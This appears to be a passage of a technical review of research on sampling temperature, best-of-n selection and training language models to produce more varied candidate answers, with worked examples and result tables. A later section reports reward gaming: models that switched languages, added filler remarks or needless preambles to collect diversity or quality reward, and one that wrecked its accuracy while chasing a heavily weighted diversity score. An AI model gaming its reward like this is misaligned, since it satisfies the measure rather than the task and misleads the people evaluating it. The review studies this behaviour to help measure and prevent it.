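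Errors in sampled text also lead to more errors. Du, Yang and Welleck (2025), in *Optimizing Temperature for Language Models with Multi-Sample Inference*, found that the average entropy of a model's next-token distribution rises slowly with temperature and then jumps. When they made the model follow the text it would have written at temperature zero, and raised the temperature only in the entropy calculation, the jump disappeared. The jump therefore occurred because the sampled text had drifted into contexts where the model was much less certain what should come next, not because a higher temperature flattens each distribution.

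Many systems limit the damage by removing unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens, and min-p sampling drops any token whose probability is below a set fraction of the most likely token's. In the example, min-p would remove all thousand bad tokens, and top-k with k = 20 would leave only 19 of them. The best temperature measured with such a filter may therefore be too high for a system without one.

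### Why the best temperature tends to rise with n

Jeong shows that, for a single prompt, the temperature that maximizes coverage is the same whether the system draws one sample or a thousand. For any number of samples n, coverage rises with p, the chance that one sample is correct, so the best temperature is the one that maximizes p. The usual explanation, that more samples make variety more useful, therefore can't be true of coverage on a single prompt.

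The best temperature can change with the number of samples only when prompts respond differently to temperature. In one of Jeong's constructed examples, half of the prompts are easy and half are hard. As temperature t rises from 0 to 1, the success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.30 on easy prompts and rises from 0.25 to 0.40 on hard ones. The best t is 0 with one or two samples, 0.32 with three, 0.54 with five and 0.67 with ten, and it levels off at 0.78.

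With ten samples, the easy prompts are almost certain to succeed at any of these settings, so lowering their single-sample success rate barely reduces coverage, while results on the hard prompts can still improve. Moving from t = 0 to t = 0.67 lowers the average single-sample success rate but raises coverage at ten samples from 97.2% to 99.0%.

The best temperature can also fall as the number of samples, n, grows. In another of Jeong's examples, only a fifth of the prompts are easy, and the best temperature falls from 1 with one sample to 0.72 with three and eventually to 0.42. A single sample does best at t = 1 because most prompts are hard and benefit from the higher temperature. But the easy prompts succeed only 10% of the time at that setting, so they become the ones that need more help as n grows. Jeong proves that the best temperature can't fall if coverage has a single peak as temperature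 changes and raising the temperature always helps prompts with low success rates proportionally more (or hurts them less).

When quality is a matter of degree, the best temperature can rise with n even for one prompt. Suppose quality is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 at a low temperature, and a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1.4 at a higher one. A perfect scorer would get better results at the low temperature with up to five samples, and at the higher one with six or more. With sixteen, the selected response averages 1.77 at the low temperature and 1.97 at the higher one. But the best of a thousand samples is only about 3.2 standard deviations above the mean, so if a higher temperature lowers the mean by much more than that, no practical number of samples will compensate.

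### Best temperatures for real models

In most measurements, the best temperature rises with the number of samples, as expected. Jeong cites OpenAI's 2021 study of Codex, a code-writing model, in which the best temperature for one model was about 0.2 with one sample and 0.8 with a hundred.

In *Llama 2*, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) at Meta reported an early result for a model tuned on human preferences. They used rejection sampling to train their largest chat model, which has 70 billion parameters. To choose a temperature, they plotted the highest reward-model score among up to 100 samples at several temperatures, for a version that had only gone through supervised fine-tuning and for one that had also gone through RLHF. For the RLHF version, the best temperature was between 1.2 and 1.3 when they drew 10 to 100 samples. The best temperature changed during training, so they concluded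 that developers need to readjust it along the way.

If RLHF had concentrated the model's outputs, one would expect the best temperature to be above 1, because a narrower distribution needs a higher temperature to produce the same spread. But the plots show reward-model scores, and nobody judged whether the top-scoring answers at 1.2 were better than those at 1.0. Unusual text gives a reward model more chances to make a large mistake, so the highest-scoring temperature may be above the one that gives the best answers.

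Du and colleagues compared 13 models on mathematics problems and 13 on short Python tasks. They took a majority vote on the mathematics problems and counted a Python task as solved if any sample passed the unit tests. They call the Python measure best-of-N with a perfect reward model, which is the same as coverage. In their detailed results for one Mistral model, accuracy rose to a single peak and then fell as temperature increased, and the peak moved to higher temperatures with more samples. Across three versions of that model, the best temperature range changed little beyond 32 samples.

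The best temperature range also depended on training. It was lowest for the pretrained Mistral model, higher for the instruction-tuned version and highest for one fine-tuned on mathematics. Across all the models, lower next-token entropy on a task went with a higher best temperature, with correlations of −0.90 on mathematics and −0.78 on code. Du and colleagues suggest 0.5 to 0.7 for general-purpose models and 0.9 to 1.1 for models fine-tuned on the task. This agrees with the Llama 2 result, though their use of top-k sampling with k = 20 may partly explain why the models tolerated high temperatures on mathematics.

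The paper also proposes a way to choose a temperature without labelled data. The method finds the temperature at which entropy starts to rise sharply, and adds 0.1 for best-of-n because one good sample is enough. The table gives the average accuracy lost at 128 samples, relative to each model's best temperature.

| Temperature | Mathematics, voting | Python, unit tests |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.6% | 22.5% |
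| 0.7 | 0.8% | 1.5% |
| 0.9 | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 1.1 | 7.2% | 4.2% |
| Chosen from entropy | 0.3% | 0.5% |

A very low temperature loses most of the benefit of drawing 128 samples, especially on code. Differences among reasonable temperatures are small. The tests used 200 mathematics problems and 100 Python problems, so the advantage over the best fixed temperature is about one problem per model.

### Pooling samples from several temperatures

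If different prompts do best at different temperatures, a system could spread its samples over several temperatures. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025) report in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling* that doing so raised coverage by an average of 7.3 percentage points for four Qwen3 models on five benchmarks.

That figure compares sample sets of very different sizes. The baseline had 1,024 samples per question at a temperature of 0.6. The pooled set had 1,024 samples per question at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2, plus one at zero, for a total of 12,289. Some of the gain could therefore come from drawing twelve times as many samples.

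Wu and colleagues made one comparison with nearly equal budgets, using Qwen3-4B on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. After they discarded correct answers with invalid reasoning, increasing the number of samples from 1,024 to 13,312 at a temperature of 0.7 solved no more problems. Pooling samples from different temperatures solved two more, a gain of 6.7 percentage points. In the main results, pooling gained 13.3 points over a temperature of 0.6 for the same model and benchmark. If the pooled score was the same in both comparisons, moving from 0.6 to 0.7 accounts for half of that gain.

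The two extra problems are evidence that temperature can matter, because thousands of additional samples at 0.7 didn't solve them. The paper's case study is much weaker evidence. The model solved one problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at 0.7 and in none at 0.9, but two successes would fall at the same temperature half of the time even if the true success rate were the same at both.

The paper also compares Qwen3-4B with a version trained by reinforcement learning, which bears on whether such training gives a model new abilities. On AIME 2025, pooling samples from different temperatures brought the base model level with the trained one. But the researchers drew 128 samples from the base model at each of a range of temperatures, and sampled the trained model only at 1.4. The trained model might have solved more problems if they had sampled it across the same range.

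Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz (2026), in *One Temperature to Rule Them All?*, compared sampling at one temperature with dividing the same number of samples among several. They typically drew 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 to 38 temperatures, for four models on code, mathematics and questions about what characters in a story believe. From these they calculated the coverage of the best division of n samples among temperatures. This division beat any one fixed temperature by about 10% for at least some values of n. Most of that advantage disappeared when they chose a single temperature separately for each n. An even spread over all temperatures did slightly worse than a well-tuned single temperature, but it is a reasonable choice for a developer who can't tune the temperature.

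Their explanation begins with the drawback of dividing a fixed number of samples between temperatures. Suppose two problems each have a 10% success rate at their own best temperature and almost none at the other's. Giving each temperature eight of sixteen samples solves each problem 57% of the time. If a temperature in between gives both problems a 6% success rate, using it for all sixteen samples solves each problem 63% of the time. Splitting is better only if the success rate at the shared temperature is less than about half the rate at each problem's best temperature. At 4%, for example, sixteen samples solve each problem 48% of the time. Problems of similar difficulty usually share a temperature that keeps the success rate above this threshold.

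Difficulty also limits which problems affect the choice of temperature. Sixteen samples almost always solve a problem with a 50% success rate per sample and almost never solve one with a 0.1% rate. Orly and colleagues calculate that, at n = 16, a change in strategy makes the most difference on problems with success rates between about 1% and 18%. The temperature used at n = 16 needs to suit only those problems, and a different temperature can suit the harder problems that matter at n = 1,000.

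Both studies measure coverage, so neither shows what a system with a reward model would return. Wu and colleagues checked answers against the ground truth to keep reward-model quality from affecting the results. They found that average accuracy was nearly the same at different temperatures, and that the gains came from problems with very few correct samples, which are the hardest for a selector. If 2 of 1,024 samples are correct, scores are normally distributed, and a reward model ranks a random correct sample above a random wrong one 90% of the time, the top-scoring sample would be correct only about one time in six. A majority vote on the same samples would almost certainly fail.

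### Changing the temperature within a response

A single temperature applies the same randomness to a choice of phrasing and to the result of a multiplication. *Control the Temperature* (Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues, 2025) instead describes switching between high-temperature sampling and taking the most likely token. In one example, the correct number after "So the cleats cost" is 20. Sampling 30 leads to a wrong final answer, even if the model takes the most likely token at every later step. Min-p doesn't reliably exclude 30, because the model may give both numbers a substantial probability.

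To find such positions, the researchers took correct solutions that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had generated by always choosing the most likely token. At each position they substituted other likely tokens, had the model complete the solution and checked whether the answer was still correct. They then trained a small classifier on the model's internal activations to predict the risk that a substitution would lead to a wrong answer, and used the most likely token wherever the predicted risk was high.

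On three sets of mathematics problems, with 25 samples per prompt, the method gave a better combination of accuracy and variety than min-p alone at high temperatures. The two differed little at temperatures of 0.5 or below.

The study didn't test selection, and its measure of variety counts distinct n-grams among correct responses. Rewording the same correct solution would raise that measure without giving a selector any different solutions to choose from. The method could also lower coverage on problems where the most likely token is the mistake. The classifier was trained only on solutions where the most likely tokens were right, so on a harder problem it might cause all 25 samples to contain the same wrong number.

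### What temperature can and can't restore

Verine and colleagues make the strongest case against raising the temperature to remedy low diversity. They separate precision, the share of a model's outputs that are acceptable, from recall, the share of the acceptable outputs that the model covers. Lowering the temperature usually raised precision, but raising it had a "limited or negative" effect on recall. On story writing and competitive programming, recall rose little or not at all before it fell. Recall rose clearly at first and then dropped to zero on a toy task of writing multiplication problems, where they had made some numbers too rare in the training data.

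So the evidence doesn't support the claim that temperature never restores diversity. Their results include another exception. For code, they define recall as pass@100 minus pass@1, the gain a perfect selector would get from 100 samples. For Olmo-1B, a small open model fine-tuned on simple Python tasks, that gain rose from 36.6 points at a temperature of 1 to about 47 at 1.6.

At the higher temperature, the model gained more from selection but solved fewer problems. Pass@1 fell from 42% to 20%, and pass@100, calculated by adding the gain to pass@1, fell from about 79% to 67%.

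How well a higher temperature restores missing answers depends on how much probability they still have. An answer with a probability of 0.01 is easy to bring back, as the three-output example showed. If one response has nearly all the probability and another has 10⁻⁴⁰, a temperature of 2 raises the rarer one to only about 10⁻²⁰. A temperature of 10 would raise its odds relative to the dominant response to 1 in 10,000, but it would do the same for every other equally improbable response, including nonsense.

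Temperature also never changes how the tokens at a given step rank by probability. If fifty other tokens are more likely than the one a solution needs, that token's probability can't exceed 1 in 51 at any temperature. A solution that depends on three such tokens would turn up, on average, at most once in about 130,000 samples.

Raising the temperature doesn't reverse tuning, because it weakens everything the model learned before tuning as much as the preferences it learned from the reward. Under the exact RLHF optimum, two responses with equal rewards keep the odds they had before tuning. If those odds were 10,000 to 1 in favour of a sensible response over a garbled one, sampling whole responses at temperature 2 would cut them to 100 to 1, even though tuning hadn't changed them.

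Verine and colleagues trained models with a different loss, one that favours recall. On the multiplication task and on stories written by Olmo-1B, these models reached higher recall than the ordinary model did at its best temperature, with the same precision.

Wu and colleagues pooled more than 12,000 samples per problem across thirteen temperatures, and Qwen3-4B still had no valid solution to 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, had none for 19. The models may be able to solve some of these problems too rarely for a solution to appear in 12,000 samples, but a system that draws sixteen would almost certainly miss those solutions too.

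## Training models to produce better sets of candidates

A higher temperature can't recover an answer that training has made almost impossible, so some researchers change the training itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning scores each response separately. The alternatives score a set of responses by its best member, or add reward for responses that differ from the rest. Because these studies change diversity on purpose, they give better evidence about the effects of diversity than comparisons of existing models, though most also change something else.

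### From the average sample to the best of k

Ordinary training raises the average reward of a single sample. Training for selection raises the average reward of the best of k samples, which researchers call max@k:

max@k = average of max(r(y₁), …, r(y_k)), over k independent responses from the policy

With a pass-or-fail reward, max@k is the same as coverage, 1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model could predict the best response to every prompt, always giving that response would be the best policy under both objectives. The best policies can differ when the model can't predict this. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems and method B solves the other 40%, but the wording of a problem doesn't indicate which will work. The table gives the best policy under each objective when a perfect checker chooses among the samples.

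| Training objective | Samples using A | Correct, 1 sample | Correct, best of 2 | Correct, best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 100% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| max@2 | 60% | 52% | 76% | over 99.9% |
| max@16 | 51% | 50% | 75% | over 99.9% |

The policies trained for selection are worse with one sample and much better with sixteen.

The new objective also concentrates training on problems that the model rarely solves. When the success rate p rises slightly, coverage rises k(1 − p)^(k−1) times as much. For k = 8, that factor is 3.8 at a success rate of 10% and 1/16 at a success rate of 50%. This weighting largely avoids the overtraining on solved problems that Chen and colleagues blame for lost coverage.

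### Credit for raising the maximum

Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, derive the training rule for max@k. The direction that raises it is the average, over many sets of k samples, of

Σ ∇ ln π(yᵢ) × max(r₁, …, r_k)

where ∇ ln π(yᵢ) is the change in the model's weights that makes response yᵢ more likely. In this form every sample in the set gets the maximum as its credit, including the worst one. The rule is right on average but very noisy.

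To reduce the noise, one can subtract from sample i's credit any number that doesn't depend on sample i. Probabilities always add up to 1, so credit that stays the same whatever sample i turns out to be cancels out on average. The highest reward among the other samples is such a number, and subtracting it gives

credit for sample i = max(all k rewards) − max(the other k − 1 rewards)

If four samples have rewards of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.2, the top one gets a credit of 0.2, because the maximum would fall to 0.7 without it, and the rest get none. If the second sample is instead a copy of the first, removing either copy leaves the maximum at 0.9, so no sample gets credit. The same happens when two different responses tie for the top score. The rule credits a sample only for raising the maximum, not for being different from the others. The frequency correction by Sinha and colleagues is gentler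 on duplicates, because four copies of a good answer share the credit that one would have received.

Bagirov and colleagues tested this subtraction, which Walder and Karkhanis had used in earlier work, and found that the best of 128 samples was worse after training than before on all five of their programming benchmarks. One possible reason is that the credits are never negative, so training reinforces the winners without directly discouraging bad samples.

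### Training on the expected maximum

The method that Bagirov and colleagues propose keeps the objective but handles credit differently:

1. Sample eight programs for a problem and score each by the share of unit tests it passes.
2. For each program, take every subset of k programs that includes it, and add up the highest score in each subset.
3. Correct for the fact that the programs came from a slightly older version of the model, because each batch is the basis for several updates.
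4. Use the result in place of the ordinary reward in a GRPO update.

Suppose k is 2 and a group of four programs scores 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, where the first two are copies of the same program. The average maximum over the pairs containing each program is 0.9, 0.9, 0.77 and 0.77. After GRPO subtracts the group average, both copies still have positive credit. On average over many groups, this rule and the subtraction above push the model in the same direction (leaving aside GRPO's division by the standard deviation), but a duplicate can receive positive credit in a single group.

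The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct on 2,490 problems from CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems. They scored programs by the share of tests passed because ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward had cut the model's single-sample success rate from 21.1% to 9.2%. The table gives the average share of tests passed by one program and by the best of 128. The ordinary runs use the same number of updates per batch as the max@k run.

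| | CodeContests, 1 | CodeContests, 128 | LiveCodeBench, 1 | LiveCodeBench, 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.317 | 0.710 | 0.266 | 0.598 |
| Ordinary RL, one pass | 0.401 | 0.701 | 0.343 | 0.608 |
| Ordinary RL, four passes | 0.404 | 0.703 | 0.347 | 0.627 |
| max@k training, one pass | 0.370 | 0.718 | 0.338 | 0.616 |

On CodeContests, max@k training gave the best result with 128 samples, but it improved on the model before training by only 0.008. With one sample, it scored 0.031 lower than ordinary training. The gain from selection fell from 0.393 before training to 0.348 after max@k training and 0.300 after ordinary training. On LiveCodeBench, four passes of ordinary training gave better results than max@k training at both sample counts, although max@k training might also have improved with more passes.

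The method did best on MBPP, where the score with 128 samples rose from 0.619 to 0.710. The strongest of the other selection-aware methods reached 0.673.

### Rewarding answers that are best in different ways

Many rewards combine several scores, such as one for each unit test. Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Vector Policy Optimization*, use these separate scores to decide which differences between answers are useful. Their method, VPO, works as follows:

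1. For each prompt, sample eight outputs, each containing three answers written one after another, so that the model can see its earlier answers when it writes the next.
2. Score every answer on each component of the reward.
3. Draw 100 random sets of weights for the components.
4. Under each set of weights, take the score of the best of the three answers. The average of these scores is the reward for the whole output.
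5. Update the model with GRPO.

With two components, a pair of answers scoring (1, 0) and (0, 1) earns 0.75, because only the better answer counts under each weighting. Two copies of the (1, 0) answer earn 0.5, and two copies of a compromise scoring (0.6, 0.6) earn 0.6. A duplicate adds nothing to the reward, but the three answers in a set share one reward, so an update also reinforces a duplicate that appears with two good answers.

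The researchers compared VPO with GRPO, max@k training and several other methods, using Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters. MuSiQue questions require combining facts from several paragraphs. In Maze, the model plans a route to collect gold and diamonds, but they lie in different corners and no route can reach both. In EUREQA, the model finds five names hidden in a chain of clues, and ToolRL tests its calls to software functions. Each table cell gives the score of the best of 3 samples, then of the best of 30, under the fixed weights used in GRPO training.

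| Task | Before training | GRPO | max@k training | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | 0.310, 0.423 | 0.711, 0.728 | 0.757, 0.802 | 0.742, 0.832 |
| Maze | 0.341, 0.714 | 0.432, 0.432 | 0.526, 0.577 | 0.512, 0.593 |
| EUREQA | 0.081, 0.153 | 0.212, 0.236 | 0.206, 0.237 | 0.213, 0.279 |
| ToolRL | 0.112, 0.123 | 0.921, 0.925 | 0.940, 0.954 | 0.897, 0.952 |

With 30 samples, VPO beat GRPO on every task, and its lead grew with the number of samples. Its lead over max@k training was clear on MuSiQue and EUREQA, small on Maze and absent on ToolRL. Each method had only one training run per task, so small differences may be due to chance.

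On Maze, the untrained model beat every trained one when each generated 30 samples. The 30 routes that the GRPO-trained model generated for a maze were so similar that the best of them scored no higher than the best of three.

VPO somewhat reduces single-sample quality. In separate runs on MuSiQue, one sample scored 0.663 with VPO and 0.735 with GRPO. With 30 samples, GRPO trailed VPO even at a higher temperature. VPO's reward also requires scoring three answers per output, but GRPO still fell short on MuSiQue with three times as many outputs.

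The number of distinct answers may explain why VPO works on MuSiQue. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues treated two answers as distinct if their component scores differed, and an answer as competent if it earned at least half of the maximum score.

| Among 30 samples | Before training | GRPO | VPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distinct answers | 4.04 | 1.33 | 3.33 |
| Distinct and competent | 0.88 | 1.09 | 2.44 |

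The untrained model produced more distinct answers than VPO, but most of them were useless. A related method generates three answers per output, as VPO does, but trains on fixed weights. Its answers on MuSiQue were also more varied than VPO's by the researchers' own measure, but the best of its 30 samples scored only 0.633.

The researchers also trained a 7-billion-parameter coding model and used it in an evolutionary search, which feeds test results back to the model over 200 rounds. They chose hard problems that neither the VPO model nor the GRPO model had solved in 30 attempts. The VPO model kept finding new solutions, while the GRPO model levelled off early. This search does much more than pick the best of n, so the result is only indirect evidence about selection.

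### Multiplying quality by difference

VPO needs a reward with several parts. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, instead reward difference in meaning directly. Their method, DARLING, has four steps:

1. Sample eight responses to a prompt and score the quality of each.
2. Use a trained classifier to group responses that mean the same thing.
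3. Give each response a diversity score, equal to the share of the other responses that fall outside its group.
4. Multiply quality by diversity, subtract the group average, and update the model.

If four of eight responses are paraphrases of one another, each has a diversity score of 4/7. With a quality of 0.9, each gets a reward of 0.9 × 4/7, or about 0.51, while a unique response with a quality of 0.6 gets the full 0.6. The method can therefore reward a mediocre but unique response more than a better one that the model repeats. The max@k objective does not encourage this. In mathematics, a wrong answer has a quality of zero, so it gets no reward however unusual it is.

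For mathematics, Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-14B-Base on 10,000 problems and tested them on four sets of competition problems. The table gives the smaller model's average accuracy, in per cent, and coverage at 128 samples.

| | 1 sample | 128 samples | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 14.3 | 50.2 | 35.9 |
| GRPO | 23.4 | 53.4 | 30.0 |
| DARLING | 26.9 | 61.0 | 34.1 |

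DARLING improved on GRPO by 3.5 points with one sample and by 7.6 with 128. For the larger model, it improved by 1.9 and 10.2 points. This is the strongest result among these training methods because performance with one sample didn't fall. The researchers think that varied attempts during training helped the model find more correct solutions to learn from.

The DARLING experiments on open-ended requests used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with a learned reward model to measure quality. On a benchmark that counts responses with distinct meanings, the model averaged 5.28 before this training, 2.08 after GRPO and 5.49 after DARLING. On AlpacaEval, a test of general requests judged by another language model, DARLING scored 55.2% and GRPO 48.7%. DARLING also differs from GRPO in not dividing by the group's standard deviation. GRPO with that change scored 52.6% but averaged only 2.28 distinct responses,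 so the diversity reward accounts for nearly all of the added variety but less than half of the quality gain.

### Giving each sample a role

*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) describes mode-conditioned training, in which the system prompt assigns the model one of six numbered roles ("You are role 1") with no further description. The model answers each request in all six roles, and a reward model scores the answers. Each answer that scores above a threshold receives a bonus equal to its distance in meaning from the nearest other answer, so an exact copy receives no bonus. After training, users can sample across the roles for variety or leave the roles out for a single answer.

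The study mainly measures diversity, but it also reports coverage on seven general benchmarks. For Qwen3-8B with reasoning turned off, training raised average accuracy from 62.9% to 73.2% with one sample and from 81.8% to 88.3% with five. The gain from drawing five samples instead of one therefore shrank from 18.9 to 15.1 points. The accuracy tests didn't use the roles, so they don't show whether sampling across roles would give a selector a better set of candidates.

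Coverage is also a poor measure on some of these benchmarks. BoolQ contains only yes-or-no questions, so five random guesses include the right answer 97% of the time. GLM-4-9B, one of the untrained models, scored 74.5% on it with one sample and 97.1% with five.

### Diversity that is only verbal, and rewards that models can game

If the diversity reward measures wording, a model can earn it by changing only the wording. Li and colleagues tested a version of their method that rewarded runs of four tokens that appeared in no other response. On open-ended requests, this version produced 3.59 distinct responses, compared with 5.49 for the version based on meaning. On mathematics, it lowered single-sample accuracy slightly below GRPO's and raised coverage at 128 samples by only one point. The model had learned to switch languages or add remarks about how hard the problem was.

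A model can also game a measure of meaning if the reward for it is too large. *Forty Shades of Blue* compares several ways to combine quality with distance in meaning. When training added the two with a weight of 10 on diversity, the diversity score rose from 0.13 to 0.98, close to that of unrelated texts, but accuracy with roles fell to 5.7%. With a weight of 1, accuracy was 68.0% and the diversity score was only 0.20. The threshold is meant to avoid this problem by withholding the bonus from poor answers, and the model trained with it kept an accuracy of 71.6% with roles.

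The threshold is only as reliable as the reward model. GLM-4-9B learned to open its answers with needless preambles, which the reward model didn't penalize. Its quality score on a benchmark of creative requests fell from 4.14 to 2.70, and deleting the preambles recovered part of the loss.

One of Li and colleagues' examples shows a milder side effect. A user asks for a single shop to buy a wallet from, without the reasoning. Before DARLING training, the 70-billion-parameter model answers "Amazon" four times. After training, its four answers name three different shops, but each adds several lines of unwanted reasons. The quality reward may have caused this, since reward models often favour longer answers.

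### Changing the prompt instead of the model

The simplest way to get different candidates is to prompt the model for them. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried this on untrained models, comparing thirty separate answers with ten outputs of three answers each. Asking for three different answers per output raised the best-of-30 score from 0.423 to 0.506 on MuSiQue but lowered it from 0.714 to 0.334 on Maze. It made little difference on the other two tasks. Most of the Maze routes scored close to zero, so the model probably struggled to write three valid routes in one output.

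Another technique, String Seed of Thought, has the model use a random string as a source of variation in its reasoning. In the tests in *Forty Shades of Blue*, it raised the average distance in meaning between Qwen3-8B's responses from 0.174 to 0.230, but average coverage at five samples fell from 86.8% to 85.7%. Coverage rose by 8.5 points on graduate-level science questions but fell by 11.8 points on following precise instructions. Numbered roles without any training did worse, barely raising diversity while lowering accuracy from 62.9% to 56.6%.

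Chung and colleagues fine-tuned a distilled reasoning model only on how solutions begin. They collected solutions from Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, using a prompt that encouraged varied first steps, mixed in 10% of the reasoning model's own solutions, and cut every solution to its first 512 tokens. With majority voting, the fine-tuned model reached 80% accuracy with 32 samples, while the original needed 256.

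The trained model needed far fewer samples, but the highest accuracy hardly changed, at 81.0% compared with 80.8%. Variety may not be the whole explanation, because a model that had learned to open its solutions like the non-reasoning one may have finished more of them within the test's tight length limit.

### Selecting with a learned reward model

Nearly all of these results depend on a selector that makes no mistakes. Bagirov and colleagues chose programs by their test results, while Li and colleagues and *Forty Shades of Blue* checked answers against a key. The four main VPO tasks used the true task score as the selector. Chung and colleagues instead counted votes.

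Only one experiment used a learned reward model to select responses. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on general requests with ArmoRM, which scores responses on qualities such as honesty and helpfulness. They then used ArmoRM's overall score to choose among about 50 responses to each of 200 new prompts.

| | 1 sample | Best of 50 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.700 | 0.741 | 0.041 |
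| GRPO | 0.741 | 0.779 | 0.038 |
| Three answers, fixed weights | 0.730 | 0.780 | 0.050 |
| VPO | 0.700 | 0.776 | 0.076 |

VPO gained twice as much from selection as GRPO did but still finished slightly behind, because its single samples were no better than the untrained model's. The researchers attribute this to ArmoRM's five scores nearly always rising and falling together, which left hardly any trade-offs for different answers to specialize in. In that case VPO's reward is close to the best overall score among the three answers, so the other two can be poor without lowering it.

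Even this experiment doesn't measure the effect of the reward model's mistakes, because it used ArmoRM to compute the training reward, select the responses and evaluate the result. Lee and colleagues checked the reward model's choices against an answer key in their experiment with assigned approaches, but they didn't train a model to vary its own approaches.
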